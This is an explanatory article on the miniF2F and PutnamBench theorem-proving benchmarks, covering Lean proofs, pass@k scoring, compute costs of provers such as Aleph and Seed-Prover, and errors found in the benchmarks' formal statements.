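# Competition-mathematics benchmarks and the practical usefulness of automated theorem provers

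## What do miniF2F and PutnamBench ask a theorem prover to do?

An automated theorem prover is an AI system that takes a mathematical statement written as code and writes a proof that a computer can check. It may be a single language model, or an agent that calls several models and tools. For years researchers ranked provers by how many competition problems they could solve, mostly from miniF2F, which covers school mathematics and olympiads, and PutnamBench, which covers a contest for North American undergraduates. Provers have now solved every problem in both collections. The obvious users of provers are people who formalize mathematics, which means writing its definitions, statements and proofs in a language a computer can check. Researchers disagree about how much those users can learn from a competition score.

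### Statements, proofs and the kernel

The language belongs to a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code and checking them. Lean's introductory tutorial distinguishes two ways a computer can help with a theorem: it can find a proof, or it can verify one that somebody else has found. Proof assistants concentrate on verifying. They require every step to rest on earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms, which makes the proofs trustworthy but slow to write by hand. An AI prover searches for a proof, and the proof assistant verifies it. AI researchers most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Other proof assistants include Isabelle, Metamath and Coq (now called Rocq).

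A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and an author can write the statement long before anyone has the proof. Here is a problem from miniF2F, under a shorter name, with the proof missing:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2) :
    a * b ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics. The next names the theorem and introduces two real numbers, `a` and `b`. The hypothesis that follows, labelled `h`, is that their squares add up to 2. The claim after the colon is that the product of `a` and `b` is at most 1. The symbol `:=` ends the statement, and `by` introduces a list of proof commands. Here `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, replaces those commands.

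Lean compiles this file and prints a warning. The placeholder, `sorry`, uses a special axiom that, according to Lean's manual, "can be used to prove anything", so a theorem that depends on it has no proof yet. People who formalize mathematics still use `sorry` constantly, because it lets them lay out a long argument first and fill the gaps later.

With the gap filled, the same theorem looks like this:

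```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2) :
    a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have key : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  nlinarith
```

Everything down to `by` is unchanged. The line beginning with `have` establishes that the square of `a - b` is not negative and names this fact `key`. It uses `sq_nonneg`, the Mathlib lemma that squares are never negative. The last line calls `nlinarith`, which tries to derive an inequality from the facts already available. Here, multiplying out `key` gives 0 ≤ a² − 2ab + b². Since a² + b² = 2, this becomes 0 ≤ 2 − 2ab, and so ab ≤ 1.

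Commands such as `have` and `nlinarith` are called tactics. Some, like `have`, carry out one step that the author has chosen, while others, like `nlinarith`, run a search. According to a reply in *How does nlinarith work?* (Tang, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, `nlinarith` adds the fact that squares are non-negative for every squared term it finds, multiplies pairs of known inequalities together, and then looks for a combination that proves the goal. Much of the skill in writing a short Lean proof is in picking the one fact that such a tactic needs to finish it.

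Lean is designed so that a bug in a tactic cannot get an incorrect proof accepted. Each tactic produces part of a proof term, a complete record of the argument, and a small core program called the kernel checks the finished term. The kernel does nothing else, according to Lean's reference manual. According to Lean's chapter on tactics, the worst a faulty tactic can cause is a confusing error message.

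The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. If someone had mistyped the 2 in the example as a 1, the same two-line proof would still work, and Lean would accept a proof of the wrong problem. Lean's guide to validating proofs treats the meaning of a statement as separate from the validity of its proof, and even the strictest check it describes relies on a human having written the statement correctly.

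The example is so short because of Mathlib. According to Rothgang's lecture slides, *Introduction to Mathlib*, the library has 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Sixty reviewers look over new material, and 28 of them can accept it. A prover working on a competition problem can use all of this if it can recall or find the right lemma.

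### miniF2F

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) released 488 formal problem statements, split into a validation set and a test set of 244 each. Developers were to tune their systems on the first and report results on the second. The project was inspired by the IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 proposal to build an AI that would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by writing formal proofs. At release it targeted Metamath, Lean and Isabelle, so that research groups that had built provers for different proof assistants could compare their approaches on a common set of problems.

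The collection is easier than the phrase "Olympiad-level" in its title suggests. Only 40 of the 488 problems come from the IMO. Another 90 come from the AMC, an American school contest, and 30 from the AIME, a harder one. More than half, 260, come from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition exercises in algebra and number theory, graded by difficulty. The remaining 68 are school and undergraduate problems that the authors chose themselves. This range of difficulty was useful in 2021, when nearly every system would have scored zero on a benchmark made only of olympiad problems.

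Contest questions often ask for a number, but a theorem prover can only prove statements. Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote the answer into the statement. For example, "What is the smallest n such that …?" becomes "prove that the smallest such n is 12", so the prover doesn't have to find the answer.

The Lean problems in miniF2F were originally written in Lean 3, which its developers have since abandoned, and several groups have produced Lean 4 editions. Google DeepMind's *MiniF2F* removes the known false statements and strengthens many others. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and English versions differed in more than half of the problems, and corrected the collection again in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. Published miniF2F scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition.

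### PutnamBench

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PUTNAMBENCH*, criticized miniF2F because standard solvers for arithmetic and logic, which use no AI, could solve many of its problems immediately. They also wanted new material because language models train on whatever is public. They took their problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, in which undergraduates attempt twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. The maximum score is 120, and the median is typically zero.

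The University of Texas at Austin team was mainly two doctoral students and five undergraduates. They formalized 640 problems from exams since 1962 in both Lean 4 and Isabelle, and 412 of them in Coq as well. Each formalization took about 25 minutes on average, plus about ten minutes for a second person to check it. The benchmark's home page, *PutnamBench*, now lists 672 problems in Lean, and the Isabelle and Coq counts are unchanged.

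PutnamBench covers a broader range of mathematics than miniF2F. Algebra (253 problems) and analysis (226) are the largest categories, with some problems counted in more than one, and it includes linear and abstract algebra, which the IMO does not cover. But the selection was limited by what the libraries could express in 2024. Only nine problems involve probability, because stating them often requires heavy theory, and Lean's support for geometry was too limited for most of the geometry problems. On launch day, Eric Wieser, a Mathlib developer, opened a problem at random and found that it needed the area of a triangle, for which Mathlib had no ready result.

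In Putnam 1988 B1, for example, the prover must show that every product ab, with a and b whole numbers of at least 2, equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. Taking x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 works, because the right-hand side is then (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which multiplies out to ab. The Lean proof supplies these values with the tactic `use`, checks that each is positive with `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, and verifies the algebra with `ring`. GPT-4, then a leading language model, found this proof on the first of its ten attempts. No system solved any other Lean problem in the launch tests, and UT Austin ranks this one among the easiest ever to appear in the competition.

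Tsoukalas and colleagues also handled answers differently. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask the contestant to find something, and finding it can be most of the difficulty. For example, Putnam 2008 B5 asks for all continuously differentiable functions f that send each rational number to a rational with the same denominator. The solutions are f(x) = x + n and f(x) = −x + n, for any integer n. PutnamBench keeps the answer in a definition outside the theorem, so researchers can ask a prover to find the answer and prove it, or they can supply the answer and ask only for the proof.

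The full task is awkward to grade automatically. In the forum thread *PutnamBench*, where Tsoukalas announced the benchmark in July 2024, the mathematician Adam Topaz pointed out that a prover free to write any answer could copy the question into the answer slot. The theorem would then say that the question is equivalent to itself, which is trivially true. Tsoukalas agreed that nobody had a general definition of an acceptable closed-form answer. The launch tests supplied the correct answers, so on this point they required no more of a prover than miniF2F does.

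### How a prover earns its score

The procedure is nearly the same for both benchmarks. The prover receives one formal statement that relies only on the standard library. It returns a proof, which the proof assistant accepts or rejects. A file can compile even if it contains `sorry`, so graders must check for placeholders and extra axioms. They must also check that the prover has not altered the statement. Lean's guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. The strictest method it describes builds the submission in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and compares the theorem with a trusted copy.

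The main attraction was automatic grading. Benchmarks in ordinary language usually compare a final number with an answer key, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. With a formal proof, software checks every step, so no human has to read it. Readability doesn't affect the score, so a tidy seven-line proof and an unreadable one of several thousand lines each count as one problem solved.

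Results appear either as a count, such as 8 of 657, or as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The k matters enormously. If a prover has probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ in a single attempt, and attempts are independent, its expected pass@k over $N$ problems is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr).$$

A problem that a prover solves once in a hundred tries has a 1% chance of counting as solved at pass@1 and about a 27.5% chance at pass@32, and is almost certain to count at pass@4096. In March 2025 Tsoukalas reported that the best system on PutnamBench had solved 8 of the 657 problems then in the Lean set, with 4,096 attempts at each, while four general-purpose language models had solved none, with one attempt at each. Those figures do not show how the systems would compare with the same number of attempts.

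Even with the same k, two provers can use different amounts of computation, because an "attempt" may be one piece of text from a language model or a long search that queries the model many times. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, raised this in the launch thread. In his group's experiments, the success rate had grown roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so he wanted papers to plot results against computing time and not just give a single number. He complained that few papers did this, although the plot would need no new experiments.

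### From a score to a claim about usefulness

Specialists in testing call a measure valid when the score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. The number of PutnamBench problems a system solves is direct evidence of whether it can prove isolated contest problems in Lean. It is much less direct evidence of practical usefulness, meaning how much a prover helps people complete formalization work they want done, at a cost and quality they accept. Inferring usefulness from the score requires some reason to believe that the ability to prove contest problems carries over to that work.

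Tsoukalas was fairly careful in presenting PutnamBench, offering it as a measure for "systems aimed at competition-math problems". It served that purpose for two years, until Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reached 672 out of 672 in August 2026. Rute, a user, welcomed the benchmark with a larger hope, that progress would apply equally to real-world problems and make proof assistants easier to use.

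*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, March 2026), whose authors include Tsoukalas, raises three objections to reading competition scores in this larger way. First, the benchmarks are saturated, with leading systems scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. Second, there is a mismatch with real work, where a theorem often depends on definitions and lemmas that exist only in the project at hand, and a proof has to fit into somebody else's code. Third, the problems are public, so solutions or close variants may have leaked into the training data, and a high score may partly reflect memory. Only the mismatch bears directly on usefulness. A saturated test can still measure the right skill, and leakage would make the score unreliable even as a measure of competition mathematics.

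## How were the benchmarks solved, and what does a full score still show?

The number of PutnamBench Lean problems solved rose from one to all 672 in 25 months, with most of the progress in the second half of 2025. The table's autumn 2025 figures come from *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026), which copied the top of the official leaderboard. Earlier figures come from Tsoukalas and colleagues, and later ones from *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) and from Logical Intelligence, which makes Aleph.

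| Date | Prover | Solved | Reported budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 660 | 18 H20-days |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 660 | 184 attempts |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | "avg. pass@1840" |
| November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | up to $100 |
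| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 H20-days |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | up to $300 more |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | up to $1,000 more |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | up to $500 more |

An H20-day is a day of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip. Aleph's later runs covered only the problems that were still unsolved.

At the end of March 2025, Tsoukalas reported that a bug in the evaluation code had rejected some correct proofs, so general-purpose models had done slightly better than the zeros first announced. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had each solved one, and the newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three.

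miniF2F was nearly finished by the summer of 2025. Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, introduced the ByteDance system that solved 243 of its 244 test problems, all but an algebra problem from the 2007 IMO shortlist. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, closed the whole test set in June 2026, though for two problems their system needed extra attempts and a proof in ordinary language as a guide. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) followed on 2 July with 100% on both the test and validation sets.

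### What changed in the provers

In March 2025 the general-purpose models often had the right idea but made errors when writing it in Lean. On Putnam 1988 B1, OpenAI's o3-mini chose the correct values for x, y and z but supplied them in a way that Lean rejected. Other models mixed the syntax of Lean 3 and Lean 4. Tsoukalas guessed that a model that could read Lean's error messages and revise its proof might take first place on the leaderboard. The next day a forum user let Claude Sonnet 3.7 do this, and it proved the problem.

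*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of repair matters by building up an agent one part at a time and testing it on 100 random PutnamBench problems. Without feedback, each language model tested solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. The largest gain came from showing the model its last failed proof together with Lean's error messages. A memory of earlier attempts gave the second-largest gain, and tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least. The finished agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 50 rounds of revision and no special training, solved 54.7% of PutnamBench at an average cost of $12.60 per problem. Ordinary coding agents can also solve some of the benchmark. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* counted 213 PutnamBench proofs from its best method around December 2025.

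ByteDance also used the checker's results to train its model by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. During training, Seed-Prover 1.5 received a formal statement and worked on it with Lean, a Mathlib search tool and Python. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the final proof and −1 otherwise, so nobody had to write example proofs or read the attempts. The team removed problems that the model already solved reliably and those it could not solve with any prompt, since neither kind would have taught it much.

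Over about a thousand training steps, the model's success rate on its training problems rose from roughly 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the trained model by itself then solved 359 PutnamBench problems with eight attempts of up to eight rounds each. The model's predecessor had needed a more elaborate workflow and far more computing to solve 331.

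Reinforcement learning of this kind needs many formal statements, and a large machine-written collection will contain false ones. Zheng Yuan raised this as a serious obstacle in the forum thread. Joseph Myers replied that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, had learned from such a collection by trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. False statements are then still useful for training, because the prover can practice disproving them. Mistral AI trained Leanstral in the same way.

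The strongest systems also split a theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it. To see why this helps, suppose a proof has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will write the whole proof correctly in a single attempt about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). If it can instead try each step separately, up to four times, and keep whatever Lean accepts, it will succeed about 97% of the time. This assumes that somebody has found the right twenty steps, which is often the hard part.

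Chung and colleagues built a system that can revise how it splits a problem into lemmas. It first writes a blueprint, a graph of formally stated lemmas and their dependencies. Separate provers work on the lemmas in parallel, and each returns a proof, a disproof or an account of where the attempt failed. A model then revises the graph to address the failures, keeping the lemmas already proved.

Putnam 1985 B1 is an example of the loop. The system needed to show that a polynomial x⁵ + … with five distinct integer roots has at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget on this lemma, but its report contained a plan. A polynomial with fewer than three nonzero coefficients is either x⁵, whose only root is 0, or x⁵ + axᵏ with a nonzero. If k is at least 2, then x² divides it and 0 is a repeated root. If k is 0, it has at most one integer root, and if k is 1, it has at most three.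 The next blueprint made each case a separate lemma, and the system proved them all in one pass.

Proposed lemmas are often false. In the same PutnamBench run, the system formally disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 problems. For Putnam 1971 A6, it proposed that every non-decreasing integer-valued function on the natural numbers with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function. The prover found a counterexample, the constant function 0, and the next blueprint added the missing condition f(1) = 1.

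A proof in ordinary language can supply the plan for a formal proof. Chung and colleagues picked nine problems, from several competitions, that their system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. The system solved all nine in a similar number of runs when it built its first blueprint from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They acknowledge that more runs without the informal proof might have solved some of the problems, but the difficulty seems to have been mostly in finding a plan and less in writing Lean.

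Tsoukalas and colleagues had predicted that progress would come both from planning proofs and inventing lemmas and from making better use of existing formal mathematics. The first half has held up better. Seed-Prover 1.5 averaged one or two library searches per attempt on Putnam problems, compared with about ten on a set of graduate algebra problems. Contest problems evidently don't need much of the library, or need parts that the model can use without searching.

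### Why the counts were never like for like

The budget column in the table has no common unit. A reader can't convert H20-days into attempts, or either into dollars, without detailed knowledge of each system. AlphaProof's score of about 56% took roughly 500 days per problem on Google's own chips. Hilbert's budget is listed as "avg. pass@1840". Breen and colleagues could not find a clear definition of this term, and their best guess was the average number of calls to the system's component models. Sources can also report different budgets for the same result. The leaderboard copy lists Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 problems at 184 attempts, while *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists the same 86 at 64.

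Single attempts differed just as much in size. For Breen and colleagues, one attempt was a session of up to 400 model calls. For Chung and colleagues, it was one blueprint with up to 16 rounds of revision. Logical Intelligence said Aleph's first 500 solutions came from "a single attempt per problem", but Aleph submitted code to Lean an average of 1,841 times for each solution.

Aleph reached its full score over four runs with rising limits. The 500 problems solved in the first run cost an average of $23.39 each. The next 137 averaged $168.20 and the next 31 averaged $349.46, including earlier failed attempts at the same problems. The final four cost about $1,084 each, based on the totals before and after the last run. Across all 672 problems, Logical Intelligence reports an average of $73.98, a range from $0.09 to $1,468.74, and a total of $49,713.80. The 35 problems still unsolved after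 the second run account for 31% of that total.

The total slightly understates the spending because it leaves out attempts on 28 problems made before their formal statements were corrected. Logical Intelligence also switched to more expensive language models for the second run, so the extra solutions came from both a larger budget and better models. The time per proof ranged from two and a half minutes to almost 70 hours.

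In the thread where Tsoukalas and colleagues launched PutnamBench, participants also argued at length about computing budgets. In July 2024, AlphaProof had just solved olympiad problems in runs of up to three days. Jason Rute worried that such a result might reflect sheer computing time more than a good method. Andy Jiang thought AlphaProof's ability to make use of three days counted in its favour, since computing was sure to get cheaper. Rute then returned to the logarithmic growth he had seen in his own tests and suggested ranking provers by the slope of the line, meaning how many more problems they solve each time the budget is multiplied by a fixed factor. Will Sawin, a mathematician, objected that the line can't pass 100%, so a prover with a steeper slope might be due to overtake its rival only at budgets where both lines have already flattened. He preferred to compare provers at equal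 budgets.

The formula for pass@k in the previous section shows where the logarithm can come from. A problem that a prover solves with probability p per attempt usually takes around 1/p attempts. Suppose the problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of attempts needed, so that as many need 100 to 200 attempts as need 1,000 to 2,000. Each doubling of the number of attempts then lets the prover solve the same number of new problems, until no harder ones are left.

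Mistral AI published a curve that shows both stages. With eight attempts per problem, Leanstral 1.5 solved 44 PutnamBench problems at 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, 244 at 200,000, 493 at a million and 587 at four million. Each doubling added about 100 problems up to a million tokens, and fewer than 50 after that. The model's score therefore rises from 36% at 200,000 tokens to 87% at four million, a wider gap than the one between most of the leading provers.

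### The statistics of a ceiling

A full score shows that every PutnamBench statement, in its corrected form, has a proof that Lean accepts. Nobody knew this in 2024. Tsoukalas's team had written no proofs for its formal statements, and he warned that some might be hard to prove only because Mathlib lacked the supporting theory.

How well the same prover would do on further problems of this kind is a statistical question. If its true failure rate is f, and the problems are independent, it solves all n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still give it a 5% chance of a full score is

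$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.45% for 672 problems, or one failure in roughly 225, and 1.2% for the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set.

This bound favors Aleph because it assumes a random sample of problems and a single test. PutnamBench left out problems that the libraries could not express, and Logical Intelligence spent more on the unsolved problems until none remained. At best, the 0.45% applies to somebody willing to spend around $1,500 on a hard problem. Under the $100 limit of November 2025, Aleph left 160 of 660 problems (24%) unsolved, some of them because their statements were faulty.

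Comparing two provers near the top is even harder. One problem is worth 0.41 percentage points on miniF2F's test set and 0.15 on PutnamBench. Suppose one prover solves all 672 PutnamBench problems and another solves 668, as Aleph did in January 2026. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one to solve each of the four problems on which they differ, and the probability that the same prover solved all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant.

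The probability is 0.063 with five problems and drops below 5% only with six, where it is 0.031. A full score on PutnamBench is therefore not significantly better than a score of 667 or more. On miniF2F's test set, the equivalent threshold is 239, which Seed-Prover passed in July 2025. Since then, it has not been possible to rank the best systems by their total scores on miniF2F.

When scores are further below the maximum, the totals alone still don't show whether one prover is better, because that depends on which problems each solved. Mistral AI puts Leanstral 1.5 ahead of Seed-Prover 1.5 by seven problems, 587 to 580. If Leanstral solved all of Seed-Prover's problems and seven more, the same calculation gives 0.016, which is fairly good evidence that Leanstral is better. If each solved dozens that the other missed, such as 40 against 33, it gives about 0.5. The two counts also have different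 denominators. Seed-Prover solved 580 of 660 problems, or 87.9%, and Leanstral solved 587 of 672, or 87.4%, so Seed-Prover has the higher percentage.

### What a solved benchmark can still measure

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the budget as well as the problems. PutnamBench can no longer separate provers with a budget of $1,500 per problem, but it easily separates them when the budget is $1. One answer to the saturation objection is therefore to compare how much different provers cost to reach the same score.

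The cost of solving these problems has fallen very fast. Aleph's first 500 solutions, in November 2025, cost $11,669, excluding spending on problems it failed to solve. In June 2026, Chung and colleagues solved 508 for $294, about a fortieth as much, even with failures included. With informal proofs as guides and up to four attempts per problem, their system solved 597 for $986. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral cost about $4 per problem and estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 cost $300 or more per problem to solve nearly the same number.

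Part of the saving comes from cheaper language models. To separate this from the effect of the system's design, Chung and colleagues ran Hilbert's published method on the model they used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It solved 83.6% of miniF2F's test set, compared with 99.2% for the blueprint method. They did not report the same comparison on PutnamBench, the source of their headline saving of more than 500 times over Hilbert, so it is uncertain how much of that saving is due to the design. They also tested simpler uses of the model on 200 random PutnamBench problems. With 32 attempts, the model solved 6.5% by writing whole proofs unaided and 54.5% with access to Lean and a library search. The blueprint method solved 76%. Differences this large are easy to detect even on a benchmark that another system has fully solved.

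People who formalize mathematics care more about a prover's cost, and whether they can run it at all, than about its place on the leaderboard. Breen and colleagues needed eight high-end Nvidia chips to host DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier specialized model, and found the setup burdensome. They estimated that running it on 1,000 problems would cost about $300 with one attempt each and $307,000 with the 1,024 attempts behind its leaderboard entry. Leanstral 1.5 uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, and anyone may download it. Its score of 587 problems is informative even though a closed system has solved them all, because users can judge from it roughly how much ability a small open model offers at low cost. However, proving a lemma in somebody's project may cost more or less than proving a contest problem.

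Solved problems are also useful for regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken). Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a prover may write code for the version it was trained on rather than the one its users have. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out in April 2025 but still used a lemma name that Mathlib had deprecated in March. In experiments by Requena and colleagues, a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's came from importing the wrong files, often because the models followed older versions of the library. The figure was about 1% for the two Claude models.

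Every statement is known to be provable, which helps here because a failure must then come from the prover, its budget or the new version. A single failure could be bad luck, so a tester would rerun the problem before drawing conclusions. Testers also have to update the test as the software changes. Eric Wieser argued in March 2025 that if everyone kept testing on a frozen version of Lean and Mathlib, the resulting models would excel at the benchmark but be far less useful to people working with the current version.

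## Do the formal statements say what the competition problems say?

Every PutnamBench statement now has a proof, so none of them can be false. Some might still be easier than the exam questions they are meant to formalize, or state a different problem. The full score also depended on corrections by PutnamBench's maintainers to 28 statements that Aleph had found faulty, at least 15 of which had been impossible to prove.

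People who formalize mathematics call a formal statement faithful if it means the same as the ordinary-language problem it stands for. Lean can check that the statement is grammatical and its types fit together, but not that it is faithful.

### How a statement can compile and still be wrong

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems, including miniF2F. Many of the errors they describe are omissions. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the formal statement was false.

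Another CombiBench problem became trivial when it was formalized in Lean. It concerned an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N, and the Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no word could meet the condition. Because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, a prover could prove the theorem without reasoning about words.

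Number types cause subtler errors. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One of the 5,560 problems in FormalMath compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Every member of M is also in N, because taking b = a + 2 gives the same number. In the Lean version, however, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so these values all give 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. The number 2 is then in M but not in N, which makes the claim false.

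Lean can also add unintended variables to a statement. If an author mistypes n as m, Lean may treat m as a new variable and silently turn the theorem into a claim about every m. In the thread where Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench, Eric Wieser reported that a handful of its statements had nonsensical variables for this reason. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off in benchmark files, so that such a typo stops the file from compiling.

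Spacing and brackets can change the meaning of a formal statement. Putnam 2017 B3 asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational for a certain function f. The PutnamBench version used `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prover proved the resulting statement false.

### Repairing PutnamBench

Twenty-three minutes after the launch announcement, David Renshaw questioned the statement of Putnam 2008 B5, which the PutnamBench paper had used as an illustration. This is the problem about functions that send each rational number to a rational with the same denominator. The Lean version introduced names, `fqsat` and `fsat`, for parts of that condition and used `:=` to give their meanings. In a theorem's list of variables, though, `:=` only sets a default value for somebody who applies the theorem later. A smaller example has the same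 fault:

```lean
theorem c_is_two (c : ℕ := 2) : c = 2 := by
  sorry
```

This means that every natural number equals 2, although it looks like a definition of `c` followed by a trivial claim. The 2 is only a default value, used when `c` is omitted. Adding a hypothesis `(hc : c = 2)` would give the intended theorem. Similarly, the Putnam statement amounted to the claim that, for any condition on functions, the functions that satisfy it are exactly x + n and −x + n, which is false for a condition that no function satisfies. Adam Topaz soon found another default parameter in the statement of 1988 A2.

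The triangle problem that Wieser had opened at random was also wrong. The statement measured the area of triangles in three-dimensional space as a volume, which is zero for anything flat. Wieser mentioned a two-dimensional measure that would work in space. Joseph Myers replied that this would probably need rescaling, and that the distance defined on the problem's coordinates would still give the wrong area. He concluded that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement until somebody has formalized a solution.

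PutnamBench had no solutions at launch, so its statements were checked most thoroughly by the provers that attempted it. Logical Intelligence gave the prover Aleph the English problems along with the Lean statements. By January 2026, according to Logical Intelligence, Aleph had produced counterexamples to 15 statements, about 2% of the benchmark, and suggested corrections that the PutnamBench team verified. By August, 28 statements, or 4%, had been corrected. Logical Intelligence checked each fix by hand, and the maintainers accepted them all into the official dataset.

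Maestro, running on Claude Opus 5, proved 669 of the 672 statements in the copy of PutnamBench that Li and colleagues used, and proved two others false. The two false statements were the formal versions of 2017 B3 and a problem about a regular pentagon. The second expressed "regular pentagon" as the condition that one can visit the five points in equal steps, but an equilateral triangle with two of its corners counted twice also meets this condition.

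A formal statement can also be false because the original problem is false, even if the translation is accurate. Maestro disproved six statements in FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems. Li and colleagues attribute three of these to errors in the Lean translation, while the other three accurately translated false claims.

Counterexamples only expose formal statements that are too strong. When a statement is too weak, the prover proves it, the benchmark records a success, and nobody has much reason to recheck the statement. Aleph could detect such an error by comparing the Lean with the English, but there was no failed proof to prompt the comparison. The corrections are therefore better evidence that PutnamBench no longer contains impossible problems than that it no longer contains ones made too easy by their formalization.

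### One miniF2F problem in three versions

For miniF2F, people have done the comparison with the English problem by problem. The third question on a 2021 AMC paper asks for x, given that

$$2+\cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{2}{3+x}}}=\frac{144}{53},$$

and offers five possible answers. In the original miniF2F, which Ospanov and colleagues call version 1, the English text includes the options and then gives away the right one, 3/4. The Lean theorem has no options. It takes the equation as a hypothesis, and its goal is x = 3/4.

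Ospanov and colleagues removed the mismatch in two ways. Version 2s ("simplified") drops the options from the English text, so that the task in both texts is to prove that x = 3/4. Version 2c ("competition") restores the exam question. Its English text no longer gives the answer, and its Lean goal is that x equals one of the five options.

The 2c goal is logically the weaker of the two, since it follows from x = 3/4 in one step. It is harder only because the prover has to work out which option to aim for. Neither goal includes the converse, that 3/4 satisfies the equation. This is probably why *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem among those with an incomplete goal.

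Restoring exam questions can introduce new mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues print version 2c of question 9 on the same paper with the answer options 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the exam's options included 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The statement is still true because the right answer, 2, is on both lists.

### What the corrections did to miniF2F scores

Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, one of them because a pair of brackets was missing. Another assumed that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and claimed that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is correct for positive r, but Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers differently from school mathematics. In Mathlib, (−8)^(1/3) is 1, the real part of a complex cube root, rather than −2. As a result, r = −(3 + √5)³, which is about −144, also satisfies the assumption, but r³ + 1/r³ is then negative.

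Oversimplified statements were far more common. The paper classes 88 problems as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. One AMC question asks for the maximum of an expression, which is 112, but the Lean goal was only to prove that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it ever reaches 112. In another problem, the answer is x = 72, but the goal was only to prove that 9 = √(x + 9).

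Unprovable statements lower a prover's score, and simplified ones raise it. With 32 attempts per problem on the test half of version 2s, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5 of the 13 problems that had previously been unprovable, but 17 fewer of the 85 that had been too simple. Its total score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%.

All five provers in the comparison scored between 5 and 10 points lower on the version 2s test set than on the version 1 test set, and a few points lower still on version 2c. The errors had made the provers look better at competition problems than they were, but had not affected their ranking, which was the same on all three versions and on both the test and validation sets.

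These models are now old. The best of them, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 82% of version 1's test set, and by mid-2026 other systems had perfect scores. Because 13 of version 1's test statements have no proof, a perfect score is possible only on a corrected edition, which may still contain simplified problems.

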